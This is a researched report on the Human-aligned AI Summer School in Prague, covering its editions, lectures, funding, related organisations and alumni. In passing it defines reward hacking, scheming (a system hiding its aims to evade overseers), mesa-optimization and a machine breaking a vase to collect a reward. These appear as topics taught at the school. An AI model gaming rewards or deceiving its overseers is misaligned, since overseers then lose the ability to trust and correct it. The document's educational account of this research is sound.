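# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague: its participants, its alumni and its place in the European alignment community

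## How the school began in 2018

The Human-aligned AI Summer School is a short, lecture-based course on AI alignment in Prague. It first ran from 2 to 5 August 2018, with about 30 students, and had reached its sixth edition by July 2026. It grew out of the Czech branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The movement also pays for much of the work of bringing new people into alignment research.

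AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and the term also covers research on that problem. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop description by Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues for the machine learning conference NIPS, compares the problem with a familiar one among people, whose incentives often differ from their employers'. Its example from computing is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Such a system sometimes "hacks" the reward by finding a way to score well without doing what its designer intended.

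An academic summer school is a series of intensive courses, often lasting a week or two, that gives people early in a research career an overview of a field. The Machine Learning Summer School is typical. Krissaane's *Machine Learning Summer School 2019* describes twelve days of courses intended to survey the subject broadly and train new researchers. Such schools can start small. Hinz (2019), who attended a well-known summer school on deep learning, reports that it began in 2005 with 20 to 30 attendees and had about 300 by 2019.

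Newcomers to alignment had few courses to choose from in 2018. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism wrote in its strategy for that year that most beginners had to learn the basics by themselves, "without textbooks or teachers". A summer school suits such a field fairly well. It needs a handful of experts for only a few days each, while a university course would need one of them for a whole term. It can also bring together students from many countries when no single university has enough for a class.

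### The six editions

The first edition ran from 2 to 5 August 2018, according to CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which supplied one of the speakers, and the engineer Ash Vardanian in *Building AI Safely*. Shah (2019) dated the second to 25–28 July in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter. The dates of later editions come from notices published before the events: *prg.ai newsletter #25*, from an association for the Prague AI scene, for 2022, *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* for 2024, *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* and *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026*.

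| Edition | Dates | Known organisers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2–5 August 2018 | Czech Association for Effective Altruism |
| Second | 25–28 July 2019 | Jan Kulveit and others |
| Third | 4–7 August 2022 | – |
| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | – |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | Epistea; Tomáš Gavenčiak |
| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 | Tomáš Gavenčiak |

The table includes Epistea, a Prague organisation that supports the school, because it received the grant for the fifth edition, according to Longterm Wiki's *Organizing the fifth Human-Aligned AI Summer School*. Gavenčiak, a researcher in theoretical computer science and AI safety, wrote on the organisers' behalf in 2025 and posted the call for applications in 2026.

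Three years passed between the second edition and the third, and none of the announcements includes a reason. The pandemic was probably the cause. The prg.ai newsletter that advertised the 2022 school also reported that a summer school on multi-robot systems was back in Prague after a year off because of COVID-19, and that the city's amateur robot competition had returned after two years away. An event that depends on foreign speakers and students would probably have had the same trouble. This is only an inference from other events in Prague, however, and it is a weaker explanation for the lack of an edition in 2023.

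### The plan behind the first edition

The Czech association was about two years old when the school began. Members of the Prague group around LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking and the risks of AI, founded it in 2016 with a few Czechs who had come across effective altruism abroad. Its first large project was a conference that year with 122 participants. While organising it, the association grew from three founders to 15 members.

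The association had already planned a course on AI safety for the summer of 2017. It wanted to hold a workshop at a university, with speakers who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and academics who studied nearer problems such as adversarial machine learning, where small, deliberate changes to an input fool a trained model. The association had trouble finding an academic partner. Some senior researchers liked the subject but were busy with their own grants and research groups. Then the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian organisation that teaches methods of reasoning and decision-making, agreed to hold workshops in Prague, and the volunteers worked on those instead. Two workshops took place in 2017, with 60 participants in total.

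In its strategy for 2018, the association revived the idea as a "Summer School of AGI Safety" for Czech and foreign participants, and described it as probably its biggest research initiative of the year. The school was meant to help students with a general quantitative education, in subjects such as mathematics, computer science or philosophy, get into research faster. The association acknowledged that the plan was uncertain, since it depended on funding and on how much time members could spare. It estimated that all of its projects that year, including the school, would cost 500,000 Czech crowns.

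Much of the case for Prague was about cost. Czech salaries were low by the standards of London or Berlin, so the association reasoned that its members could do little good by earning money and giving it away. They could instead offer cheap skilled work and cheap events. A conference with European reach cost much less in Prague than in either of those cities, flights connected it to many British airports, and much of Germany lay within four or five hours by road. These reasons would have applied equally well to almost any international course, not just one on alignment.

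### What the students heard

The fullest account of the first edition is *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* (Trazzi, 2018), a summary that an attendee posted on LessWrong on 11 August, less than a week after the school closed. It covers about 15 hours of talks, though Trazzi warned that it was incomplete and might contain misunderstandings. Trazzi wrote it partly to remember the talks, explaining that "After three days, my memories are already starting to fade", and was unsure how much would remain in the long term.

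A good part of the programme dealt with value learning, which means inferring what people want from how they behave. Daniel Filan, the speaker from CHAI, taught its main technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would best explain observed behaviour instead of looking for behaviour that earns a given reward. A Bayesian version assigns probabilities to possible rewards and updates them as it observes behaviour. To test each possible reward, it must first calculate how someone with that reward would behave, which quickly takes too much computation. Another method needs less computation because it assumes that the probability of people choosing a course of action rises exponentially with its reward, which makes the calculations easier to approximate.

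Filan's lectures addressed a weakness in both methods, which assume that a person does a task without regard to the AI. In fact, people slow down or exaggerate in order to teach. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning therefore describes the situation as a game between a human and an AI. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is, which gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn from the human's behaviour. Trazzi also recorded reasons to doubt the whole approach, including that it relies heavily on a model of how rational people are, and that the true reward may not be among the possibilities the system started with.

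Other talks covered how rational people are. Daniel Braun presented a theory of bounded rationality, which treats a decision as a search that takes effort. Getting from a starting point B to a choice A takes effort proportional to −log P(A|B), where P(A|B) is the probability of A given B, so each halving of that probability adds the same amount of effort. A sensible agent weighs the gain from a better choice against the effort of finding it, and will often settle for less than the best.

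Victoria Krakovna's subject was side effects, the damage a machine might do while pursuing its goal. Penalising a machine for any difference from what would have happened had it done nothing can backfire. A machine rewarded for saving a vase from breaking could collect the reward and then smash the vase, because the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna's answer, relative reachability, penalises the machine for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been by default. Breaking a vase is therefore penalised, since it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. The method produced safe behaviour in small simulated grid worlds, but it remained unclear how to define "by default" and whether the approach would work in a much more capable system.

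Abram Demski gave two talks on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of reasoning agents. After the first, on the axioms of decision theory, several listeners, including Trazzi, asked Demski what the point had been. This is one attendee's impression of one talk, but it suggests that at least part of the programme was well above an introductory level. The list of topics is fairly reliable, since the summary matches CHAI's report that Filan taught inverse and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, as well as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system plans in steps larger than single actions. However, the two accounts are not fully independent, because Filan commented on the summary before it was published.

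### A school in August and a camp in October

Two months later Prague hosted a second event for people who wanted to work on alignment, the AI Safety Camp, from 4 to 14 October 2018. A commenter on Trazzi's summary, writing as one of the organisers, explained how the two differed. The school followed the academic pattern, with talks by senior researchers, coffee breaks, social events and the backing of a university, and left students little time for their own research. The camp was "the complement", with plenty of time for independent research but not much of a programme, no senior speakers and no university behind it. The comment does not name the university, though Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School*, an event listing that appears to date from 2022, gives the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University as the venue. By 2018 the association had found the kind of partner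 it had sought without success a year earlier.

The camp's founders made the same distinction. Linda Linsefors, who had the original idea for the camp, and a co-author wrote that it "is not a summer school" and contrasted it with the one in Prague. The camp had no teachers. Teams chose their own topics and ran their own projects, though they could write to experienced advisers. The founders expected all participants to be convinced already that alignment mattered.

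The first camp was a ten-day stay in Gran Canaria in the spring of 2018. Participants spent most days on team research, with some sessions to help teams that had got stuck, and a participant initiated the only scheduled lecture, on the game-playing system AlphaZero. For the Prague camp, the organisers asked teams of three to five people to prepare online for seven weeks beforehand, and hoped that each team would finish with a research paper, a substantial blog post or a body of published code. The school didn't ask for any such output, so a student could leave with a much better grasp of the field but no work to show, which makes the school's effects harder to trace.

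Someone could learn the field at the school in August and then try to contribute to it at the camp in October. The organiser's comment reports "a substantial overlap" of both organisers and participants but gives no numbers, and how many students attended both is unknown. The overlap among organisers is easy to confirm, since the Czech association ran the school and helped to run the camp. Jan Kulveit, a researcher on alignment and complex systems who counts the school among his projects, also joined a camp team that October with Linsefors. *HLAI 2018 Field Report*, written by a visitor who came to Prague for a conference held between the two events, cites the school and the coming camp as evidence that the city was "rapidly becoming a hub for effective altruists in Europe", though the writer was an effective altruist too and was staying with another.

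### Participants in 2018 and 2019

The figure of about 30 students for the first edition comes from CHAI's note on Filan's teaching. It describes one speaker's audience, so the full number may have been somewhat higher. That is about the same size as the deep learning summer school in its first year, and slightly larger than the Gran Canaria camp, which accepted 25 people and lost four of them before it began. Little is known about the students' occupations. The association had hoped for a mixture of Czechs and foreigners with quantitative degrees, but it wrote this months before anyone applied. Word of the school reached St Petersburg, where a representative of the Russian effective altruism society interviewed Vardanian about AI safety shortly before the school opened, though it is unclear whether anyone attended from there.

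The main surviving outside opinion of the first edition comes from a funding decision. In November 2018 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the effective altruism movement, gave Kulveit the full $21,000 he had requested for a second year. Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund November grant decisions* that the first school "appears to have gone well". They relied on public material and on what some of them knew privately about participants and their experiences, so their verdict seems to reflect good reports heard through personal connections. The grant still carries some weight, because the fund turned away most of the more than 50 applications it received from smaller projects. But the fund managers had rushed the round to finish before the end-of-year giving season, and they passed over promising applications that they had no time to evaluate properly.

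The second edition focused on "optimization and decision-making", a narrower theme than the previous year's survey. Applications were due on 15 June 2019. No headcount or description of the participants has been found.

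## The alignment and rationalist community in Prague, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, the year of the school's second edition, Kulveit and a few colleagues founded Epistea to study and teach rationality. They ran an experimental workshop on group rationality that summer and planned a series of workshops for 2020, including one in Britain. The pandemic halted the series, and most of the original staff moved to other projects, according to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*.

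Epistea was also the name of a coworking space behind a Prague tea room, which Czech effective altruists had shared since 2016 or 2017 with members of the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong and CFAR. *SSC Meetups Everywhere*, a list of gatherings for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, has directions to the "Rationalist coworking space Epistea" through the tea room. The two groups overlapped so much in Prague that it is often hard to say which group an event belonged to.

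Epistea restarted in 2022. Irena Kotíková, who had organised various communities for years, needed a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that would handle her projects' payments and accounts. She and Kulveit decided to make Epistea an umbrella organisation, which she would lead. By May 2023 it had four full-time staff and four contractors. It supported the school, Kulveit's research group and a research fellowship, and helped projects with accounts, visas, travel and events. It had no institutional funding and relied on project grants and the overhead fees it charged.

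Responsibility for the school gradually passed from the Czech Association for Effective Altruism to Epistea, though some of the same people stayed on. Epistea was involved by May 2023, but its exact role in the 2022 edition is unclear.

### The Alignment of Complex Systems group

Kulveit and Gavenčiak started the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in 2022. It belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small institute at Charles University with experts in subjects from statistical physics to cultural anthropology. The 2022 summer school was apparently held there too. One of the group's first funders was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. ACS can pay competitive salaries because a non-profit works alongside the academic group. Being part of a university also lets it supervise master's and doctoral students, and the founders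 hoped that joining ACS would harm an academic career less than independent research would.

The group's first research plan began with "alignment interfaces", the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI company and its AI, or the company and its government. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought the problems at different boundaries probably interact strongly. For example, an AI that served its owner faithfully and was very good at persuasion might solve the problem between AI and owner but cause serious trouble in politics. Researchers usually study one boundary at a time, which is reasonable if the problems have little to do with each other.

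Much of the plan concerned agents made up of other agents, as a company is made up of employees. Game theory describes how agents on the same level cooperate or compete, but there is no equally good mathematics for how a company and its employees shape each other's goals. Social choice theory, for instance, covers only one direction, from individual preferences to a collective one. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" that covered both directions.

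The same idea applies to a single person. Suppose a person has several parts, each with its own utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). The parts share the same beliefs about the world and settle their differences by some rule, such as a vote. An AI "aligned" with this person might serve the winner of the vote or try to satisfy every part, and these aims can conflict. The AI's task might also be easier if the person became more consistent, and ACS considered it potentially dangerous for an AI to push people that way. A third project dealt with a world of many AI systems, none of them strong enough to take over.

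A commenter on the announcement objected to the whole approach, arguing that the boundary between developers and a single powerful AI is far harder and deadlier than any other, and that nobody has a workable plan for it. On this view, work on the other boundaries would mostly give people an easier problem to think about. The other boundaries matter little if the first very capable system settles everything that comes after it, but ACS's questions become hard to avoid if many systems of similar strength exist side by side.

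By October 2025 the group's interests had shifted somewhat. *ACS is hiring* (Kulveit, 2025) advertised positions on the psychology and social behaviour of language models and on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence over society bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. The jobs paid $80,000 to $300,000 a year. ACS was still a small team, but its researchers could now live outside Prague and work in London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

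### Conferences, workshops and residents

From 13 to 15 May 2022, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) held a conference for effective altruists at Charles University's Faculty of Arts. In *EAGxPrague 2022*, CZEA said it expected more than 500 people, about four times the attendance of its first conference. The programme covered AI alignment and AI governance, as well as global health, animal welfare and the lessons of COVID-19.

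After the conference, Kotíková's team decided to bring people back for longer and organized the Prague Fall Season, about three months of events and shared office space beginning that September. According to its 2022 website, residents received a stipend, a desk and reimbursement for travel and housing, while other visitors could apply to stay for up to two weeks.

The best figures come from *A New Model for Global Community Building*, notes on a talk Kotíková gave in Berlin in 2023. The season had 27 residents, who stayed for 9.2 weeks on average, or just under five person-years in total. This was a useful but modest addition to a community with perhaps 20 full-time workers. Some residents worked on AI safety, and others on animal welfare, forecasting or pandemic preparedness.

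The number of visitors is less certain. Kotíková's team tracked about 150, and 357 people joined the season's online chat. Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors when it announced the next season. Epistea's figure may include people who came for a single event, and Kotíková's team may have missed some visitors.

CFAR's workshops were the main attraction. After nearly three years without holding one, CFAR advertised four in the Czech Republic that autumn, each free and lasting four and a half days. They drew 137 participants, more than twice as many as the Prague workshops of 2017. The workshops took place in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, so these participants added more to the season's attendance than to the life of the city. The season's other events included the AI Safety Camp.

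Residents and visitors worked at Fixed Point, a house in the Vinohrady district that Epistea had set up for the season. It had five floors, up to 50 desks, a common room for 60 people and a guesthouse with 10 beds. At its busiest, the building held about 55 to 60 people. One visitor who had since worked from several such offices called it by far the best. Kotíková was more critical in the Berlin talk. She said her team had started a programme, an organisation and a building at the same time, and one of the three was always short of attention. Residents wanted clearer guidance, and it was hard to maintain a stimulating intellectual atmosphere while people came and went.

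Funding soon became tighter. Kotíková mentioned the FTX Foundation when explaining why the first season had seemed possible, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022, while the season was still running. By May 2023, Fixed Point was moving from subsidised desks to paid membership. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* lists membership at €880 a month, including lunch, with discounts for students and people on low or irregular incomes. Fifty members at full price would have brought in €44,000 a month, but Epistea was still looking for a long-term funder, so it probably did not expect fees to cover everything.

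Epistea narrowed the second season, in 2023, and asked visitors to share the cost of the house. The ten-week residency was for teams of three to five people, with each member spending at least 20 hours a week on a project about rationality or the study of how people form beliefs. Epistea compared the format with AI alignment research programs but chose a different subject, although a project could contribute to both fields. The Prague Fall Season (2023) expected 30 residents and had no money to support short-term visitors. It is unknown how many residents finished their projects.

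### Camps and fellowships

The school also shares organisers with several programs that have looser ties to the city. One is Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), the fellowship that Epistea supported. Its fellows spend a summer studying parallels between intelligence in nature and in machines. Anna Gajdová, one of the four people who posted the school's 2026 call for applications, helped run an early round of the fellowship. She had also worked with Kulveit on Epistea's first workshops.

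Gajdová has also advertised two summer camps for teenagers and young adults, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) and the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). Epistea described ESPR as a Prague project in 2023, although the previous year's camps had been in Oxford. PAIR is linked to ACS mostly through its staff. Kulveit directed the camp in 2023 and 2024, and Gavenčiak has taught there. PAIR lists Mihály Bárász, one of ACS's first collaborators, as a director for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Most campers could not attend the school until several years later, and there are no figures on how many did.

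In March 2025 Kulveit and Gajdová announced another experiment, a summer workshop on collective cognition called EXP. Its subject is similar to that of Epistea's 2019 workshop on group rationality and to ACS's interest in groups that behave like agents. The same few people have returned to these ideas through several organisations, and the school is one of their more regular projects.

### What was still active in 2026

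Some of these projects have left no sign of activity since 2023. The table gives the latest that is known of each.

| Project | Latest known activity |
|---|---|
| The school | Sixth edition, July 2026 |
| PAIR | Directors named for 2026 |
| ACS | Recruiting researchers, October 2025 |
| Epistea | Supporting the school's fifth edition, July 2025 |
| EAGxPrague | Conference, May 2025 |
| EXP | Workshop announced for summer 2025 |
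| Prague Fall Season | Second season, autumn 2023 |
| Fixed Point | Community meetup and second season, autumn 2023 |

ACS was very probably still active in 2026. Late in 2025 it offered contracts of one to two years, and both of its founders were among those who posted the school's call in May 2026. The evidence that Epistea was still active is weaker, since its part in the sixth edition is unknown. Fixed Point may well have closed. The promise in its 2023 announcement to stay open covered only that year, and the last known event there is a gathering listed in *Prague Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023). Losing the house would have mattered to people who wanted to stay in Prague for months, but much less to a four-day school with a university venue.

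### How large a hub?

The organisers of the first Prague Fall Season called the city "a second-tier EA Hub", smaller than London or the Bay Area but probably at least as large as any other in continental Europe. They were trying to persuade people to come, so they had a reason to overstate its size. They counted about 20 people working full time with organisations such as CFAR, ESPR and the forecasting platform Metaculus, and about a hundred in the wider effective altruist and rationalist communities. Another supporter of the season put the number of full-time workers at about 15. Someone else replied that a quick headcount in Berlin had found more than 30. That comparison favours Berlin, though nobody explained exactly whom they had counted.

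Surveys can't settle the matter either. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 6.7% of respondents lived in London, 5.7% in the Bay Area, 7.0% in Germany and 5.8% in the Netherlands. It discusses Zurich and Paris as major hubs, both with many students, but doesn't mention Prague. Elsey and Moss also warn against reading changes in a city's share as growth or decline, because an energetic local organiser can persuade many more people to fill in the survey. This would be a particular problem in a city with about a hundred possible respondents.

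The number of effective altruists in a city is a poor measure of its alignment research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety in 2022, and about 1,100 in 2025. Even if all 20 of Prague's full-time workers had worked on AI safety in 2022, they would have made up only 5% of the field. But most of the organisations the organisers named worked on forecasting, rationality or disaster preparedness. The city's alignment group, ACS, had only just started.

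Some readers doubted that more hubs were a good idea. One worried that cities would spend charitable money competing for the same people, but guessed that Prague would mainly attract people who lived nearby or had no hub of their own. A defender of the plan replied that relying on one giant hub was dangerous because a political backlash in the United States could damage the whole movement. The organisers also argued that people from Eastern Europe and Asia could often get a Czech visa more easily than a British or American one.

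The evidence better supports calling Prague a regional meeting place. EAGxPrague returned in May 2025. Its organisers planned for 300 attendees, fewer than in 2022, and described the main audience as people from Central and Eastern Europe. Kulveit was one of the speakers on AI, two months before the school's fifth edition.

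## Who attended from 2022 to 2026: selection, numbers and career stage

Since 2022 the school has aimed at a narrower audience than a conference such as EAGxPrague. In calls for applications, the organisers name four groups: researchers who want to learn about alignment, PhD students, people who do machine learning research outside academia, and "talented students". The wording has hardly changed between editions. These calls are the best evidence of who attended, because the organisers do not appear to have published a headcount, a list of countries or a breakdown by career stage for any edition in this period.

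The four groups include almost everyone from a bright undergraduate to a senior engineer, but the requirement for prior knowledge excludes many more people. The school lasts four days and focuses on ways of thinking about alignment, which leaves no time for the basics, so the organisers assume that attendees understand current machine learning methods and some of the theory behind them. For 2022, *prg.ai newsletter #25* gave deep learning and reinforcement learning as examples of these methods.

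This requirement discourages many people from applying. Most people who have never studied machine learning will not apply, because they can see that they would struggle to follow the lectures. A lawyer or civil servant interested in AI policy would probably not apply either. Those who do apply are probably already studying or working in a technical subject, and some would have found a way into AI research without the school.

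In 2022 the organisers asked for slightly more. According to Privacy Salon's listing, they recommended a basic understanding of the alignment problem, specification gaming (which includes reward hacking), instrumental goals (which help with almost any final goal, as money does) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model).

That year they also invited evolutionary biologists, behavioural economists and specialists in statistical mechanics who wanted to apply their expertise to alignment. This fits the interests of ACS, which was then in its first year. Neither the recommended reading level nor the invitation to other disciplines reappears in the calls for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

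### Applications and fees

The organisers review applications as they arrive, so a late applicant who meets the general standard may still find no places left. This favours people who hear about the school soon after the call goes out, such as regular readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment research), where the organisers posted their calls.

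Applicants had little time in 2026. *AI Safety Events & Training*, a weekly newsletter from AISafety.com (2026), listed the school among newly announced programs on 21 May, less than eight weeks before it began. The organisers expected most places to be filled by mid-June. By comparison, applications for a July 2025 summer school near London closed on 7 March, and applicants were due an answer by 10 April (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Events*). Anyone accepted to the Prague school in mid-June had about four weeks to arrange travel and perhaps a visa. This probably made the school easier to attend from within Europe, although there are no figures on where participants came from.

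The fifth edition seems to have filled more slowly. In late June 2025, about a month before it started, Gavenčiak wrote that the school still had room and asked readers to spread the word. The organisers had already accepted "a very strong cohort", but particularly wanted to reach students and researchers who were new to alignment and had a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. Earlier applicants may mostly have known the field already, which would be consistent with where the organisers advertised, but Gavenčiak didn't describe the people accepted so far in any more detail.

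The school's acceptance rates for 2025 and 2026 are unknown, because the numbers of applicants and acceptances are unknown. Places were still open in June 2025, but not necessarily because few people applied. The reviewers may have been strict, or some people may have cancelled. For 2026, the organisers forecast that the school would fill by mid-June, but they did so while urging people to apply early. Even a school that fills by then may have accepted nearly everyone who applied.

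The organisers do not explain in their calls how they choose among qualified applicants. Two courses that AISafety.com listed in the same newsletter are more explicit. The Iliad Intensive, which lasts three or four weeks, selects people by their estimated mathematical strength, and ML4Good, an eight-day bootcamp, is open to people of all backgrounds. The Prague school falls between them, since it expects technical knowledge but does not publish a measure of ability.

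Cost may also have affected who attended. The calls for 2025 and 2026 mention no fee, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised places at its school as free, £250 or £500. In June 2025 the Prague organisers had extra funds to support some participants, so at least some people must have faced costs, if only for travel. The number of people helped and the amounts they received are unknown.

### Planned places and grants

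The only recorded sizes come from Long-Term Future Fund grants, each for a school of a stated size. The fund had also paid for the second edition.

| Edition | Planned participants | Grant | Grant per planned place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (2022) | 150 | $110,000 | $733 |
| Fourth (2024) | 130 | $160,000 | $1,231 |
| Fifth (2025) | 120 | $115,000 | $958 |

The first row is the most reliable because it comes from the fund's own account of its grants, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The other two come from Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records from elsewhere. Its entry for the 2022 grant, *Organize the third Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, matches the fund's account in amount and planned size, which is some reason to trust its copies.

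The fund's report lists Gavenčiak as the recipient of that grant, while Longterm Wiki lists the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Both could be right if Gavenčiak applied and the association handled the money. In that case, the association still had a part in the school in 2022, shortly before Epistea's involvement became clear.

The organisers hoped to host 150 people in 2022, about five times as many as at the first edition, but the fund approved that year's grant in March, about five months before the school opened. The late vacancies in 2025 show that attendance could differ from the plan. If 90 people had come in 2025 instead of 120, the same grant would have worked out at $1,278 each. Student volunteers also make attendance harder to count. In 2022 the organisers advertised for students with good English to prepare the venues and help with logistics, and these students would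 have been present without taking a participant's place.

The grant per place also does not measure what the school cost. Participants' fees or other funders may have covered part of the budget, and the grant records do not rule this out. The grant per place rose by 68% from 2022 to 2024 and then fell by 22% in 2025. Inflation may account for some of the rise, but a change in the share paid by others could produce the same pattern, so these changes do not establish that the school became much more expensive and then cheaper.

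The figures still allow a rough comparison. Bergal and colleagues also describe a grant of $72,827 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a two-day workshop in Japan with about 40 guests. That is about $1,820 a person, or $910 a person per day, compared with $183 a day for each planned place at the 2022 school. Half of the guests in Japan were to be alignment researchers from the United States and Britain, so long flights probably explain much of the difference. Even so, the fund paid fairly little for each person it hoped to reach in Prague, though participants there may have paid for more of their own travel.

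The fund's opinion of the school is harder to judge for 2022 than for 2018, because the 2022 grant is listed in a table that gives no reasons. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund approved 37% of all applications, or half of those it did not reject at first sight, so it was selective but not especially so. It raised its standard at the end of 2022 because it had less money. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Its later grants to the school are therefore slightly better evidence that it thought well of the school, though it expected its standard to keep changing.

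Organisers of similar events have published actual attendance counts. STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* (2025) reports more than 60 participants at a three-day school in London in July 2025, the month for which Prague had planned 120. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) reports 129 attendees, almost exactly the number planned for Prague, at a one-day workshop in Vienna on 21 July 2024, the day after the fourth Prague school ended. The workshop brought together established experts just before a major machine learning conference and had 11 invited speakers, including Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. People could easily have gone from the Prague school to the Vienna workshop, but there is no sign that many did or that the organisers coordinated the two events.

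No planned size is known for 2026.

### From language models to strategy and back

The subjects taught also affect who applies. In 2018 the lectures were largely about inferring a person's goals from behaviour. By 2024 the school had turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One topic was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers. A second model is trained to predict their preferences, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. The organisers planned to cover how these methods work and where they fall short.

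The rest of the 2024 programme consisted of an overview of alignment, tests of how models behave, interpretability, alignment theory, and situations involving many people and many AI systems. An engineer who trained language models would have recognised much of this. The overview made the school more accessible to people who knew machine learning but had read little about alignment.

The organisers divided the 2025 programme into three areas. The technical part included scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them at a task, and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result. Another part covered theories of agency, cooperation among many agents and bounded rationality, which was also a subject at the first edition.

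The third area, AI strategy, was new as a main strand. It covered how soon powerful AI might arrive, how to govern it, how economists model its development, and the risk of gradual disempowerment, which ACS also studied. This might have attracted economists or policy researchers with some technical training. To reflect this, the organisers wrote that "much of" the content was technical, where they had written "mostly" in the previous year's call. They still required an understanding of machine learning, and they presented strategy partly as something that could inform technical research. The strand was probably more useful to machine learning researchers interested in policy than to policy specialists.

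The 2026 programme was again "mostly technical". It began with the older arguments for AI risk and how well a decade of evidence supported them. One concerns mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues its own goal, possibly different from the one its developers intended. Another concerns scheming, in which a system hides its aims to get past the people overseeing it. These sessions would have suited newcomers, and perhaps sceptics who wanted to hear the case examined.

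Other parts assumed more familiarity with how companies build models. One covered post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into a usable assistant. It included character training, which shapes the traits and values a model displays, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Another part covered whether capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. If an AI's concepts resemble human ones, people may find it easier to specify what they want it to do. The organisers also planned to continue the broader discussions of 2025 with a session on how to align a whole civilisation after human-level AI arrives.

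### The speakers in 2025

The organisers announced ten speakers for the fifth edition, and seven of them had university posts or affiliations. Two were at Oxford and one each at Cambridge, KU Leuven and the University of Texas at Austin. The other two worked in Prague, Kulveit at Charles University and Vojta Kovarik at the Czech Technical University. Some of the academics had a second affiliation, such as Lewis Hammond of Oxford, who also worked for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

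The remaining three came from companies. Noah Siegel worked at Google DeepMind and Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. Standa Fort had worked at both and left for a start-up that had not yet announced its work. Hubinger was due to speak remotely, so Siegel was the only current employee of a leading AI company participants could expect to meet in person.

Six of the ten speakers had a connection to a university in Europe, which made the line-up good for a student looking for a doctoral supervisor or collaborator there. It was less useful to someone hoping to enter government, because no speaker was listed with a public body or policy institute, even though governance was on the programme.

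## Where participants went, and how the school compares with MATS, ARENA and the AI Safety Camp

The organisers do not appear to have published an alumni list, a follow-up survey or an evaluation of any edition. The schools of 2022, 2024 and 2025 had 400 planned places in total, but the only participant whose later work is easy to follow attended in 2018. Speakers are much easier to trace, but most were established researchers before they came to Prague, so their careers are not evidence of how the school affected its students.

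### Two people from the first edition

Michaël Trazzi, the participant who wrote the summary of the 2018 lectures, went on to host *The Inside View*, a podcast about existential risk from AI. Its guests have included the alignment researchers Neel Nanda and David Krueger, as well as Katja Grace and Holly Elmore, who discussed AI governance. Trazzi has also made documentaries, and in 2026 he helped organise protest marches in San Francisco. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to commit to stop developing more powerful models if every other major company did the same. He expected about 140 people at the march on 21 March and about 200 on 11 July, two days before the sixth school opened.

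This is a career in communication and activism more than in research, and Trazzi is not known to have credited the school with any of it. The 2018 summary was already an attempt to explain alignment to people who had not attended, so Trazzi had the interest and some of the skill within a week of the school's end. The lectures may have strengthened both, but they are unlikely to have created them in four days.

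Ash Vardanian, the engineer who gave an interview in St Petersburg shortly before the first edition, is a contrast, although it is not certain that Vardanian attended. By 2018 Vardanian had spent three years building fast software for machine learning, and planned to go to Prague partly because the dates suited another trip. Vardanian saw no point in guessing the plans of an AI much cleverer than people, and worried more about states and businesses using weaker systems to gain power. Asked about future work on AI safety, Vardanian expected to keep working on AI itself.

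That is what happened. In notes added in 2025, Vardanian was still developing AI infrastructure, including a widely used search engine for the numerical representations that AI models produce, and had lost interest in reinforcement learning "almost instantly". Even if Vardanian attended, this would not be a failure of the school, since Vardanian had no plan to change careers. But it is probably common for people to attend a course and then go back to what they were doing, and they seldom write about it. This case is known only because Vardanian republished an old interview.

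No participant is known to have later worked in government or at a policy institute. Few probably did, given the technical entry requirements, though some may have done so without mentioning the school in a public biography.

### Inferring an effect from a career

Successful alumni are easier to find, so even a longer list would overrepresent them. Even programs with complete lists of their participants lose track of them. The organisers of the AI Safety Camp had recorded two alumni at Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on technical alignment. After an alumnus there pointed out that some were missing, an organiser searched LinkedIn profiles and found six in total, including two co-founders. If the organisers could miss four people at one well-known organisation, an outsider without a participant list will miss far more, especially people in obscure jobs.

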